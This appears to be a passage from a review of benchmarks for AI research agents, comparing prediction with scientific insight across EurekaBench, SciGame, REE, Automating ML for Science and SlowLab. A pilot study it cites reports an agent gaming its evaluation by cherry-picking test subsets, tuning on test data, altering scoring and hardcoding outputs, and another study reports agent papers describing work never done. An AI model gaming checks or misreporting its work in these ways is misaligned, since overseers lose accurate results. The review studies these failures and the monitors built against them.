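| Score | Number of exact rules | Quality minus a charge for experiments |
| Noise | Mostly in the causal world | In every experiment |
| Limit on experiments | 24 hours | A charge after the first 15 |
| Runs reported | Best of three in each world | All 50 in each configuration |

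If a model does well at law discovery and badly on the alloy, the scores can't show why. It may be better at explaining than at optimising, but it may also handle noise badly, spend too much on experiments or have had one lucky run in three.

The two tasks also use different systems, so the pairing can't show whether an agent that improves a result also learns how the system works. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) describes CausalGame, which comes closer to testing this by using one system for both. Agents design drones for a simulated battle and experiment to improve them. The leading models rarely worked out why the surviving drones survived, and they usually didn't win the game either.

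A more controlled test would put two groups of agents in the same system, tell one group to get the best result and the other to find the rules, and then test both groups on both tasks. Psychologists have run similar experiments with people.

### People who optimise and people who explain

Schauble, Klopfer and Raghavan (1991), in *Students' transition from an engineering model to a science model of experimentation*, studied 16 American fifth- and sixth-graders, who are usually 10 to 12 years old. The children worked on two problems, one about boats in a canal and the other about springs, over six 40-minute sessions. They tried to produce the fastest boat or the longest spring when working as engineers, and to find out which factors made a difference and which did not when working as scientists.

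The goal changed how they experimented. In a review of this research, *The Development of Scientific Reasoning Skills*, Zimmerman (2005) describes the engineers as trying very different combinations to see what happened and focusing on factors they already believed mattered. The scientists worked more systematically, testing factors alone and in combination. They also explored more widely and tried harder to establish that some factors had no effect.

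The children who began with the engineering (optimisation) problem and then moved to the science problem improved the most at drawing correct conclusions from valid evidence. The study had only 16 children, so this effect of order is uncertain.

People may also pursue an engineering goal without being asked. Zimmerman describes a 1989 study by Carey and colleagues in which seventh-graders investigated why a mixture of yeast, flour, sugar, salt and warm water bubbled. Before any teaching on the subject, the students tried to make the mixture bubble again instead of finding out which ingredients caused the bubbling.

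Research on adults and older students often compares specific goals, such as reaching a target value, with general ones, such as exploring a system. *Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review, reports that people with less specific goals tend to learn more about the underlying rules. It discusses two explanations. According to cognitive load theory, working towards a target uses up attention that people need for learning. Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak proposed in 1996 that people solve problems by searching through both possible rules and possible actions, and that a specific target leads them to neglect the search for rules. The review also cites studies in which specific goals helped learning.

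Difficulty seems to be one factor. In *When the goal gets in the way*, Pretz and Zimmerman asked people to predict how a balance scale would tip with different weights at different distances from the centre. Some people with a general goal discovered the rule. Among those who never discovered it, people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on the hard problems than people with a general one.

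## Accurate prediction without scientific insight: EurekaBench

EurekaBench requires the same agent to predict how a system behaves and to explain it well enough for other scientists to learn from the explanation. Geng and colleagues built the test with ten scientists, who helped choose 26 problems that researchers have only partly solved. Ten are in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry. The problems come with 306 yes-or-no questions, about 12 each, on what a good explanation should reveal.

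### One problem: the Antarctic ice shelf

An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet. The ice flows slowly under its own weight, and its speed depends on its viscosity, or resistance to flow. The ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched, and the agent has to find out why.

1. **Reading the task.** The agent receives the scientific background and the puzzling observations. The instructions ask for an explanation and for insights, and warn that another scientist will assess the insights as well as the predictions.
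2. **Building a simulator.** The agent writes its own program with FEniCSx, an open-source package for solving the equations of physics. One set of equations balances the forces in the ice, and another makes sure that no ice appears or disappears. The agent can change the viscosity, the shape of the shelf, its boundaries or the equations themselves, and each run returns maps of the ice's speed and thickness.
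3. **Comparing explanations.** Claude Fable 5.1's log mentions three candidate laws. In one, the ice seems to resist equally in all directions, while the other two single out the vertical direction and the direction of flow. The law based on flow direction fitted badly at first, with an error about 20 times that of the others. Claude traced this to places where the ice hardly moves, because the direction of flow changes abruptly there and upsets the calculation. It tried two repairs, and both worked. It rejected one because that repair silently dropped part of the equation, which did no harm in the test case but would give wrong results wherever the flow curves.
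4. **Submitting.** The agent hands in its explanation, program and log, which should also record failed approaches. The whole submission, including any supporting evidence, can take up to 1 GB.

Claude's repair was careful, but it dealt more with the calculation than with the ice. The experts who reviewed the logs chose this passage as an example of an unclear explanation because readers have to decode settings such as "EPS_DIR" to follow it.

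The problem has nine insight questions, which cover why compression and extension differ, how the ice's resistance varies with direction, and which measurements determine its viscosity. A program could predict speeds well without helping to answer any of them. For example, it could adjust a separate viscosity for every patch of ice until the speeds matched, which would show where the ice is stiff but not why.

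### How the scores work

Each submission gets three scores:

- **Scientific constraints** are basic assumptions of the field. An ice law that created ice from nothing, for instance, would break one. The agent doesn't have to prove these assumptions, but its explanation must not contradict any of them.
- **Predictive accuracy** comes from running the program on held-out data. Each prediction criterion gives a score between 0 and 1, and the result is their average.
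- **Scientific insight** is the share of insight questions that a judge can answer from the explanation, with evidence.

Let P be the sum of the prediction scores, I the number of insights, and n_P and n_I the number of criteria of each kind. The combined score is

(P + I) / (n_P + n_I) if the explanation satisfies every constraint, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the ice problem had three prediction criteria, and an agent scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on them and got credit for four of the nine insights. Its predictive accuracy would be 80%, its insight score 44%, and its combined score (2.4 + 4) / 12, or 53%. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge each submission separately, and the final score is the average of their scores. If one judge found a broken constraint and the other did not, the agent would get about 27%.

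### Results

Geng and colleagues tested seven models at maximum reasoning effort. For the human reference, they scored the explanations that scientists have reached so far.

| Model | Combined | Prediction | Insight | Problems with a broken constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
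| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6% | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human reference | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two best agents were 1.4 points behind the human reference on prediction. On insight, Claude Fable 5.1 was 27 points behind and GPT-6 Astra was 40 points behind. No agent surpassed the scientists on prediction on average, although the paper's abstract describes agents as doing so. The agents' predictions are accurate only relative to the human reference, because the scientists' own explanations scored less than half the available marks.

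Agents that predict about equally well can differ a lot in insight. In astrophysics, the three Claude and two GPT models scored between 67.1% and 69.8% on prediction, but between 33.6% and 63.4% on insight. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, leaving out ties, the agent with the better predictions had the lower insight score 39.9% of the time. If the two scores were unrelated, this would happen about half the time, so good predictions are a weak sign of insight.

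### What the constraint rule does to the ranking

The human reference broke no constraints, so its combined score is a weighted average of its other two scores. Its figures imply that insight has roughly 70% of the weight. Without the penalty for broken constraints, those weights would give Claude Fable 5.1 about 44%, Claude Opus 5 about 38% and GPT-6 Astra about 35%. Astra is ahead of Opus 5 in the table only because it broke constraints on fewer problems.

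Failure on more than half of the problems may be less serious than it sounds, because a problem counts as a failure if either judge found even one broken constraint. If a problem had six constraints and an agent satisfied each independently with a probability of 90%, it would satisfy all six only 53% of the time. The rule still makes sense, because an explanation that contradicts something basic is wrong however well it predicts. But the count doesn't show whether an explanation has one fault or is wrong throughout.

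*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) applied a similar rule to whole research papers. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper, with a list of conditions that any good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 follow-ups each, and none of the 135 met every condition. These conditions set a higher standard than EurekaBench's basic assumptions, so the two failure rates aren't comparable. It is harder to blame a strict standard for the 114 papers that failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

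### How the agents investigated

Geng and colleagues argue that agents treat discovery as numerical optimisation. The scores alone can't establish this, because an agent could also lack insight after trying and failing to explain the system. The logs and explanations of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which the experts reviewed, are better evidence.

The clearest case is a river problem built on a simulator that turns rain and temperature into streamflow using 15 properties of the land, such as how quickly water drains from the soil. The agents had to estimate those properties from the streamflow. Some properties barely affect the flow, and for these the safest guess is the middle of the allowed range. GPT-6 Astra added a penalty that pulled uncertain values towards the middle, which cut its average error from 0.189 to 0.134. It acknowledged that this was not evidence that any real catchment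 had mid-range properties. The experts objected that both agents had improved the method for estimating the properties without investigating the scientific question behind the problem.

The agents still learned something about the system. Claude worked out that one drainage property affects the flow only when the upper soil store overflows, so it can't be inferred from a record without overflows. Geng and colleagues list this among the agents' useful observations.

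Agents also didn't follow up on doubts or leads they had noticed. In one problem, they had to explain why two models of how heat and particles spread through ARC, a fusion reactor design, give values for its power that differ by a factor of two. Claude suspected that a minimum value built into the simulation was distorting the results, but never lowered it to check. Astra measured how the models responded to changes in temperature and density, but did not explore whether a different kind of turbulence would improve the reactor.

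Other conclusions went beyond the data. In a problem about how the worm *C. elegans* navigates, Claude watched a simulated burst of activity for six seconds and concluded that nothing in the circuit adapts slowly, but a test that short can't rule out changes that take a minute.

Some of the experiments were good. In another worm problem, Astra investigated why extra inhibition made a nerve cell respond less to a rhythmic signal. The inhibition might have lowered the cell's voltage or let current leak out through the membrane. Astra added inhibition along with enough excitation to keep the voltage at −14.52 millivolts. The response was still 36 times smaller, so a change in voltage could not be the cause.

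### Whether the comparison with scientists is fair

The insight questions are based partly on findings from the same research that serves as the human reference, which partly explains why the scientists score well. The questions also include open problems and the experts' own suggestions, which helps explain why the reference scores 69.7% and not 100%. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent gets no credit for a discovery that their questions don't cover, and suggest adding more questions. They don't estimate how much of the gap comes from the scientists' advantage.

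One of their experiments gives an idea of its size. They ran Claude Fable 5.1 again on two problems, with two kinds of help:

| Help given | Worm neural activity | ARC reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder that a good explanation should also open up new research | +10.0 points | +7.9 points |
| The insight questions themselves | +32.5 points | +15.8 points |

The figures are the gains in the insight part of the combined score. Given the questions, Claude found many more of the insights with the same tools, so much of its difficulty on these problems was in knowing what to look for. Geng and colleagues point out that scientists facing a new puzzle don't have such a list either, but the scientists in this comparison had already found some of the answers used to make the list. The smaller gains from the reminder suggest that some of the gap comes from what agents aim for, although two problems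 and one model are little evidence.

Both judges are language models that also appear in the table as contestants. They come from different companies, which limits the effect of favouritism, and the link between prediction and insight is similarly weak with either judge alone. Geng and colleagues concede that judges may accept confident claims too easily, and their experts found some of the marks too generous. The fusion expert rated Claude Fable 5.1's submission the best they had reviewed on the ARC problem, but compared it to the work of a master's student. If the judges were generous only to the agents, the true gap is larger than the table shows.

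The insight score also partly reflects the judge's own work, because the judge can run new experiments to see what follows from an explanation. In a separate check, the judges had no simulator and gave credit only for insights that the agent had stated and deliberately tested. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. The stricter rules explain some of this drop, but the drop also suggests that Claude often submitted explanations without working out what followed from them.

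The agents had four hours per problem, while the scientists had as long as a normal research project takes. Geng and colleagues don't test longer runs. The agents made between 55 and 206 calls on average, well below the limit of 1,000 iterations, so they probably did not run out of steps. But time mattered in at least one case. The experts criticised the agents for explaining the worm's nerve signals without checking that these produced the right movements. According to Claude's log, the full-body simulation took 25 seconds to compute one millisecond of movement. At that rate, four hours would cover just over half a second, and the behaviour lasts for seconds. Claude named a check that needed less computation, simulating the muscles, but guessed the result instead of running it.

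Some of the worm problems may also have lacked necessary information. On the navigation problem, GPT-6 Astra reported that it had to predict "steering" and "reorientation" signals, but that the task didn't define which cells they came from. It asked for clarification and submitted what it called a checkpoint, without claiming to have found the mechanism. Claude chose the cells itself, and the experts criticised it for not justifying the choice. If Astra's description is right, both failures began with the same gap in the instructions. Astra's caution may also help explain why it broke fewer constraints than Claude but earned fewer insights, since an explanation that makes fewer claims is less likely to break a constraint or contain an insight.

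With only 26 problems, small differences in score are weak evidence. If the gap between an agent and the human reference had a standard deviation of 30 points across problems, the average gap would have a standard error of about 6 points. Chance could then easily produce a 1.4-point gap in prediction but would be very unlikely to produce a 27-point gap in insight. Six of the problems also overlap because they use the same worm simulator. The gap in insight is probably real, but its size depends heavily on who chose the questions.

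### Whether other tests find the same gap

DiscoverPhysics and SciGame also score prediction and explanation separately. Both find that an agent can do well on one and badly on the other, but neither finds the same pattern as EurekaBench. They have no human reference, so they can't show whether agents fall further behind people on explanation than on prediction.

In DiscoverPhysics, a model judge marks each explanation out of 10, using a guide written by people. For a world where the force fades exponentially with distance, an explanation must identify the right kind of force and roughly estimate its range to get full marks. An agent that describes an ordinary power law gets 4 to 6. Wiemann and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of the 11 models, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest explanation score. But the two were effectively tied on explanation, scoring 0.59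 and 0.61 out of 1, each with a standard error of 0.03.

GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its predictions continued to get better. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on both up to the limit of 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues interpret GPT-5.5's results as a sign that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. EurekaBench's experts described similar behaviour.

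In individual runs, accurate prediction and identifying the right force did not always go together. In one world, Qwen3.5 predicted paths almost perfectly with an inverse-square law, but the true force fades more slowly with distance, and the judge gave it half marks. In another, GPT-5.5 identified the right force in four of five runs but still failed on prediction. One of the test particles passed through the centre, where the calculated force becomes infinite, and in one run the program placed the particle far outside the area. An agent that understands the physics can therefore score low on prediction because of a fault in its program.

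SciGame separates three things: predictions within a tolerance, the exact formula, and the explanation. The figures below, from Zhao and colleagues, are for altered versions of recently published laws, with agents choosing their own experiments:

| Model | Predictions within tolerance | Exact formula | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.6% | 16.7% | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6% | 13.9% | Not compared here |
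| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.6% | 1.4% | 0.815 |

Astra did almost perfectly on both prediction and explanation but rarely found the exact formula. Terra's explanations scored well but its predictions nearly always failed, which is the reverse of EurekaBench's result.

A wrong formula can predict well over a limited range. For example, x − x³/6 differs from sin x by only about 0.05% at x = 0.5, but at x = 3 it gives −1.5 when sin x is 0.14. Zhao and colleagues found that strong models often fitted polynomials like this one instead of looking for a formula with a physical basis. However, an exact match is a harsh standard. On unaltered classical laws, Astra's predictions were always within tolerance, but it gave the exact formula in only 63.3% of runs.

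Explanation scores in SciGame are high partly because its standard is lower than EurekaBench's. The judge checks whether the agent correctly describes how the inputs affect the result, draws a valid comparison and stays within its evidence, but is instructed not to require an underlying mechanism. On the ice shelf, an agent could meet this standard by describing how speed changes with thickness and stress, whereas EurekaBench would also require an explanation of why. GPT-6 Astra also judged its own explanations, so its score of 0.988 needs confirmation from another judge.

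## Beating expert scores by repeated improvement: REE and related tests

Current agents often beat expert-developed methods when a program can score every attempt and the agent only has to raise that score. The broadest evidence comes from the Research Entrance Exam (*REE*; Xuan, 2026), which has 100 open-ended research problems in 23 domains. The problems come from active research, and specialists in each field reviewed them. The agent gets a working starter solution and up to 12 hours to improve it. It can test changes on development data, but its final score comes from hidden cases. It wins if it scores higher than an established expert solution run under comparable conditions.

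Claude Opus 5.5 won on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), GLM-5.3 won on 67 problems and Grok 4.7 on 61. A program could score the output of every problem, so none required physical experiments, new data or human judges.

### Putting different problems on one scale

One problem may measure prediction error and another running time, so REE scores all results on a common scale, with the expert solution as the reference. Benchmarks often build such a scale from two fixed points. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-BENCH*, an earlier test of repeated improvement, use

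score = (M − M_start) / (M_expert − M_start)

where M is the agent's result, M_start the starter's and M_expert the expert's. The starter gets 0 and the expert solution gets 1. If the starter has an error of 0.50, the expert solution 0.40 and the agent 0.38, the agent scores 1.2. With a better starter, at 0.41, the same agent result would score 3. The size of a lead on this kind of scale therefore depends partly on how weak the starter was. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, uses a similar formula with an estimate of the best attainable result in place of the expert's. The paper warns that such scores are not percentages of human capability.

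REE's headline figures avoid this problem because they count wins. Claude Opus 5.5 won on 86 of the 100 problems, and by more than five points on 72 of them. Each model had only one run per problem, and an 86% win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points at this sample size, so chance could easily explain Claude's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Beating a solution is not the same as beating an expert

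REE compares agents with finished solutions, not with scientists working for the same 12 hours. Scientists given a starter and a clear target might also beat some of these solutions. In *RE-Bench*, an earlier set of seven machine-learning research problems, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and 24% of the attempts matched or beat strong reference solutions.

METR, the evaluation group behind that test, also compared experts with agents built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents did better with two hours per problem, but the experts did better with eight. REE's two best agents surpassed the expert solutions within two hours on average. These agents use much newer models, so the earlier result may no longer hold, but only a comparison with people given the same amount of time could settle that.

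In *ResearchGym* (February 2026), an agent using GPT-5 beat a paper's withheld solution in a single run on one task. By November, agents commonly beat human work on some tests. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has six tasks in building AI systems, and at least one agent beat the human baseline on five of them. Claude Opus 5.5 trained a language model from scratch to a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 12.77, against 14.17 for the baseline.

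Agents beat expert scores less often when they have to write the key part of the code themselves. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that deletes a paper's main contribution from its code and gives the agent five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 papers.

### Where the gains come from

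Xuan reports that the best solutions by REE's two leading agents mostly adapted or combined the field's established methods. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the source of such gains in more detail, using older models, in *Automating ML for Science*. Their test has 20 published benchmarks in 11 scientific domains, with tasks such as removing noise from dark-matter data and identifying molecules from mass spectra. The agent starts from the best published model in the benchmark and has eight graphics processors and 12 hours to improve it.

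In a pilot, Zhong and colleagues gave an agent the original code and data for 12 tasks and found severe gaming on five. The agent reported results for a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose settings, changed the scoring method or wrote final outputs directly into the code. For the main test, the team kept the test data away from the agent and had a second agent calculate the score and a third inspect the records. The third agent flagged no runs, and it caught every known case of gaming from the pilot when the team checked it on them.

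| Model | Average improvement | Median improvement | Benchmarks with a worse result than the published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 3.1% | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 4 of 20 |

On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the published result, but picking the best of four makes this easier. Two very large gains account for about half of Claude Opus 4.6's average gain, which would be 5.4% without them. Gemini's figures are probably too high, because it often failed to save a usable model and the team reran it until it did.

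Most of the changes were routine machine-learning engineering. Claude Opus 4.6 mainly tuned settings, such as how fast a network learns, and changed its design. Its largest gain on images of Mars came from replacing an object detector with a better-suited one, which raised the detection score from 16.5 to 30.4. Claude also repeatedly described a common way of lowering the learning rate during training as a creative breakthrough.

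### More than tuning

These gains still required more than numerical optimisation of settings. Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 again on six benchmarks, with the same time and hardware, but let it change only the settings. Random search and a form of Bayesian optimisation chose the values. The table compares this restricted run with the average of four unrestricted ones:

| Benchmark | Any change allowed | Settings only |
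|---|---|---|
| Classifying brief events in the sky | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Predicting DNA activity | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Removing noise from dark-matter data | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Predicting properties of chemical mixtures | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Finding features in images of Mars | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| Calculating power flow in electricity grids | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning alone produced about a tenth to a half of the full gain. Most of the rest came from choosing better methods. This takes knowledge of machine learning but not necessarily of the science, since an agent can pick a better detector without learning anything about Mars.

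*Pro² Agent* (2026) also reports that, on five hard data-science tasks, solutions tended to score higher when the agent had found more of the techniques used in winning human entries. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show how much each technique improved the scores.

The narrow search was partly a habit that instructions could change. Zhong and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions, which told the agent to review the literature, test its boldest ideas first and check every hour whether it was only adjusting settings. With these, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 4.4% to 8.1%. Some of the extra gain required more computing, and on several image tasks the improved systems took more than ten times as long to produce an answer.

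### The power-grid idea

The clearest case of domain reasoning comes from the electricity task. In a power grid, generators, users and power lines connect at points called buses. The task is to find the voltage at every bus so that the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it. The error score measures how far the predicted voltages are from this balance.

The published model is a neural network that learns mainly by imitating solved examples. The voltages it predicts can be close to the right ones and still leave the power out of balance. In two of its four runs, Claude Opus 4.6 also trained the network to reduce this imbalance, which a program can calculate from the predicted voltages and the laws of electric circuits, without a solved example. Those two runs cut the error by about 65%, and the other two cut it by about 30%.

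The original task also had a loophole. Its grids were small enough for an exact solver, and the score ignored running time, so an agent could get a nearly perfect score by calling the solver. With the extra instructions, Claude cut the error by 91%, partly by refining the network's answer with the power-flow equations. Zhong and colleagues count this as a real domain insight, but for longer runs they closed the loophole by penalising slow answers and using a grid of 2,000 buses, where the exact solver is too slow to use at scale.

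The solver uses the Newton–Raphson method, which improves a guess x for the solution of f(x) = 0 by repeating

x_new = x − f(x) / f′(x)

where f′(x) is the slope of f at x. Take x² − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is 1.41421. From a poor guess of 10, the method gives 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.444 and 1.4145. From a guess of 1.5, it gives 1.4167 and then 1.41422, so two steps from a good guess get closer than five from a poor one. In a grid, x stands for all the voltages at once and each step is expensive, so a good first guess saves a lot of time.

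GPT-5.4, running in Codex with the extra instructions, combined the two methods. The network quickly produced approximate voltages, and the solver started from them. A rule then gave each case zero to four solver steps, depending on how far its power was out of balance. The standard solver takes 50 steps. The error fell from 1.157 to 0.006, a reduction of 99.5%.

Part of this accuracy came from spending more time on each answer. When the system processed many cases together, it took about 54 milliseconds per case, while the network that Claude Opus 4.6 developed for the same task took 3.3. When they processed cases one at a time, the times were much closer, at about 85 milliseconds for the system and 68 for the network.

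### What three days added

This result came from one of four three-day runs, all with the extra instructions. The other task was to forecast ecosystem carbon over 40 years.

| Task | Model | Change in error on the final test | How the agent spent its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% lower | Tried many designs in 12 hours, then tuned learning rates for 60 |
| Power grid | GPT-5.4 | 99.5% lower | Tried designs for about 24 hours, then combined the network and solver |
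| Carbon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% lower | Found one real improvement |
| Carbon | GPT-5.4 | 25% higher | Made no progress for nearly 40 hours, then blended many models |

On the carbon task, both agents had done better in their 12-hour runs, which cut the error by 35.3% for Claude and 17.9% for GPT-5.4. With one run of each length, chance could explain some of the difference, but the extra 60 hours didn't guarantee a better result.

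GPT-5.4's carbon run also shows how repeated improvement can backfire. The agent chose from 1,449 sets of predictions, keeping the blend that best matched the validation data, a set of cases reserved for comparing models. With that many choices, some match by luck. Its error on the validation data fell by 37%, but its error on the final test rose. These results aren't fully comparable, because Zhong and colleagues report the first for the blend and the second for a single model, so some of the increase may come from dropping the blend.

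Diminishing returns also appear in *Frontier-Eng* (Navers Lab and Einsia.AI, 2026), which tested eight models on 47 engineering tasks, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it. The chance that the nth attempt beat all earlier ones fell roughly as 1/n. The improvements also shrank, with the kth about 1/k as large as the first. If both rules held exactly, an agent would make about five improvements in its first 100 attempts and only two more in the next 900, which would raise its total gain by roughly 15%.

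The 1/n rule doesn't show whether an agent is learning. If a program makes n independent random guesses, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last one sets a record with probability 1/n. An agent that learns might follow the same pattern if improvements become harder to find as its solution gets better.

### When feedback helps less

OPT-BENCH measures learning more directly by comparing an agent that sees its earlier attempts and their results with one that does not. Li and colleagues tested 19 models, most of them now old, on 20 machine-learning tasks and ten combinatorial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. After 20 steps, GPT-4o did better when it saw its earlier attempts and results on 18 of the 20 machine-learning tasks, but on only four of the ten combinatorial problems.

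A plausible reason is that the two kinds of feedback carry different information. If a new setting raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 82%, the agent can try changing it further in the same direction. A message that a route visits one city twice identifies a mistake but not a shorter route, and fixing the mistake can lengthen the rest of the route. GPT-4o often started a new solution instead of repairing the old one.

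The contrast is less sharp for the other leading models, which did better with feedback on 11 to 15 of the machine-learning tasks. Coin tosses would give 14 or more wins about 6% of the time. Ten combinatorial problems are also too few to distinguish four wins from an even split. The models also had to write out each combinatorial solution directly, whereas they could write programs for the machine-learning tasks.

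Newer agents that can write their own solvers do much better on combinatorial problems. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026) compares them with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on 180 problems. On 39% of the large cases, Claude Fable 5 came within 1% of Gurobi's result or beat it, without taking longer. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), agents wrote programs that matched or beat commercial solvers on some very large factory-scheduling problems. They did best on problems with structure that general solvers don't exploit. That study tested few kinds of problem, and its choice of cases may have favoured the agents.

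### Two ways to read a win

Combining known methods is a large part of ordinary science. A physicist with noisy dark-matter data benefits from a better filter even if the technique comes from image processing, and noticing that a technique from one field suits another takes skill. The restricted runs showed that automatic tuning could not produce most of the gains. Developers had already tuned ten of the 20 published models, so the agents were not just finishing neglected work. On this reading, REE's agents do in hours something that researchers are paid to do.

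But a high score is weak evidence of understanding, as the gap between prediction and insight in EurekaBench showed. Claude Opus 4.6 made large gains on both the Mars images and the power grid. The Mars gain came from a better general-purpose detector, while the power grid gain came, in the best runs, from a law of physics. This difference is visible only in the agents' methods and records, not in the percentages.

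The difference matters when conditions change. The balance of power follows from physics, so an engineer can expect it to hold in a grid the network wasn't trained on. A combination of models that happened to match one set of carbon data may not fit another.

### Research without a score to climb

METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. It also estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

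Results were less favourable when Epoch AI graded models by hand on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

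These results are compatible with REE's. An agent that can measure every change doesn't need to recognise a good idea in advance, because it can tell from the score afterwards. In Epoch AI's tasks, the models had to judge the quality of the work themselves, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

Agents have shown similar weaknesses on longer projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on open questions and sent their papers to AI reviewers. When the reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their findings and continued with the same approach. Both stopped with more than half of their budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

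Epoch AI has also built a test, InnovationEval, to study whether AI can take over AI research and development. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports that the early answer is "No". This question is stricter than REE's, because an agent can beat an expert solution on REE's 86 problems with methods that other people invented.

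## Slow experiments that cannot be undone: SlowLab

An agent in REE can revise its solution and read the new score many times in 12 hours, while greenhouse trials take months and allow very few attempts. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a competition in which six algorithms each ran a real greenhouse compartment for a single crop of up to 11 weeks, so each had only one try.

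*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests language-model agents on a simulated version of this problem. The agent must wait 180 days for each crop, whereas SciGym and BoxingGym return results at once. It runs four greenhouse compartments for a year and then recommends one way of running them. After planting a crop, the agent can only let it grow or destroy it.

### The rules of a campaign

For each crop, the agent chooses a policy made up of six set-points, which stay the same until harvest:

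| Set-point | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Day temperature | 18–26 °C |
| Night temperature | 15–22 °C, and never above the day temperature |
| Carbon dioxide | 400–1,200 parts per million |
| Extra light | 0–16 hours |
| Warming above the target before the vents open | 2–6 °C |
| Humidity at which the vents open | 70–90% |

Every site has a different crop variety, building and set of prices. One variety may prefer temperatures 1.5 °C higher than another, and the greenhouse cover lets through 75% to 88% of the light, depending on the site. The agent never sees these crop and building properties, so it has to learn from its own crops which policy suits the site. The paper's abstract says the prices are hidden too, but its specification lists them as public.

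When a crop finishes, the agent learns the crop's margin, which is the value of the harvest minus costs such as heat, electricity and planting. The agent may plant up to 16 crops, make up to 32 decisions to plant, stop or recommend, and call the interface up to 128 times. The calendar leaves time to finish only eight crops, two in each compartment, because a crop planted on day 0 finishes on day 180, cleaning takes two days, and day 183 is the last day for planting. Testing every combination of one high and one low value for each set-point would take 64 crops.

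At the end of the year, a program scores the recommended policy π in weather the agent never saw:

J(π) = (1/6) × Σ m(π, d, w)

Here m is the margin of a crop planted on date d in weather year w. The sum covers two planting dates, 1 January and 2 July, in each of three years of real Dutch weather. If the January crops earned 34, 30 and 35 euros per square metre and the July crops 25, 22 and 28, the score would be 174/6 = 29. Profits and losses during the campaign don't count.

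### One year at one site

Ding and Feng print the log of a campaign by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, chosen by a rule they had fixed in advance. On day 0 the model planted two compartments under the same policy and left the other two empty. It checked the crops' climate and growth from time to time, and on day 150 it decided to wait for the harvest. The two crops earned 22.45 and 20.49 euros per square metre.

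On day 180 the model planted the two empty compartments, giving one more light, heat and carbon dioxide than before and the other less. The crop given more lost 15.58 euros per square metre, and the crop given less earned 8.79. The model then fitted a statistical model to its four results and recommended the policy it had started with.

This campaign finished only four of the eight crops that would have fitted into the year. Its results also mix the effect of the policy with the effect of the season, because crops grew under the original policy in the first half of the year and under the two alternatives in the second. Planting again under the original policy on day 182 would have shown how much of the difference came from the season.

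### Results on 48 sites

Ding and Feng preregistered the study, fixing the number of sites, the models, the prompts and the statistical tests before the main run. They tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, with two campaigns per model on each of 48 new sites. For comparison, they scored a standard grower setting, a single policy that was chosen on separate development sites and needs no experiments.

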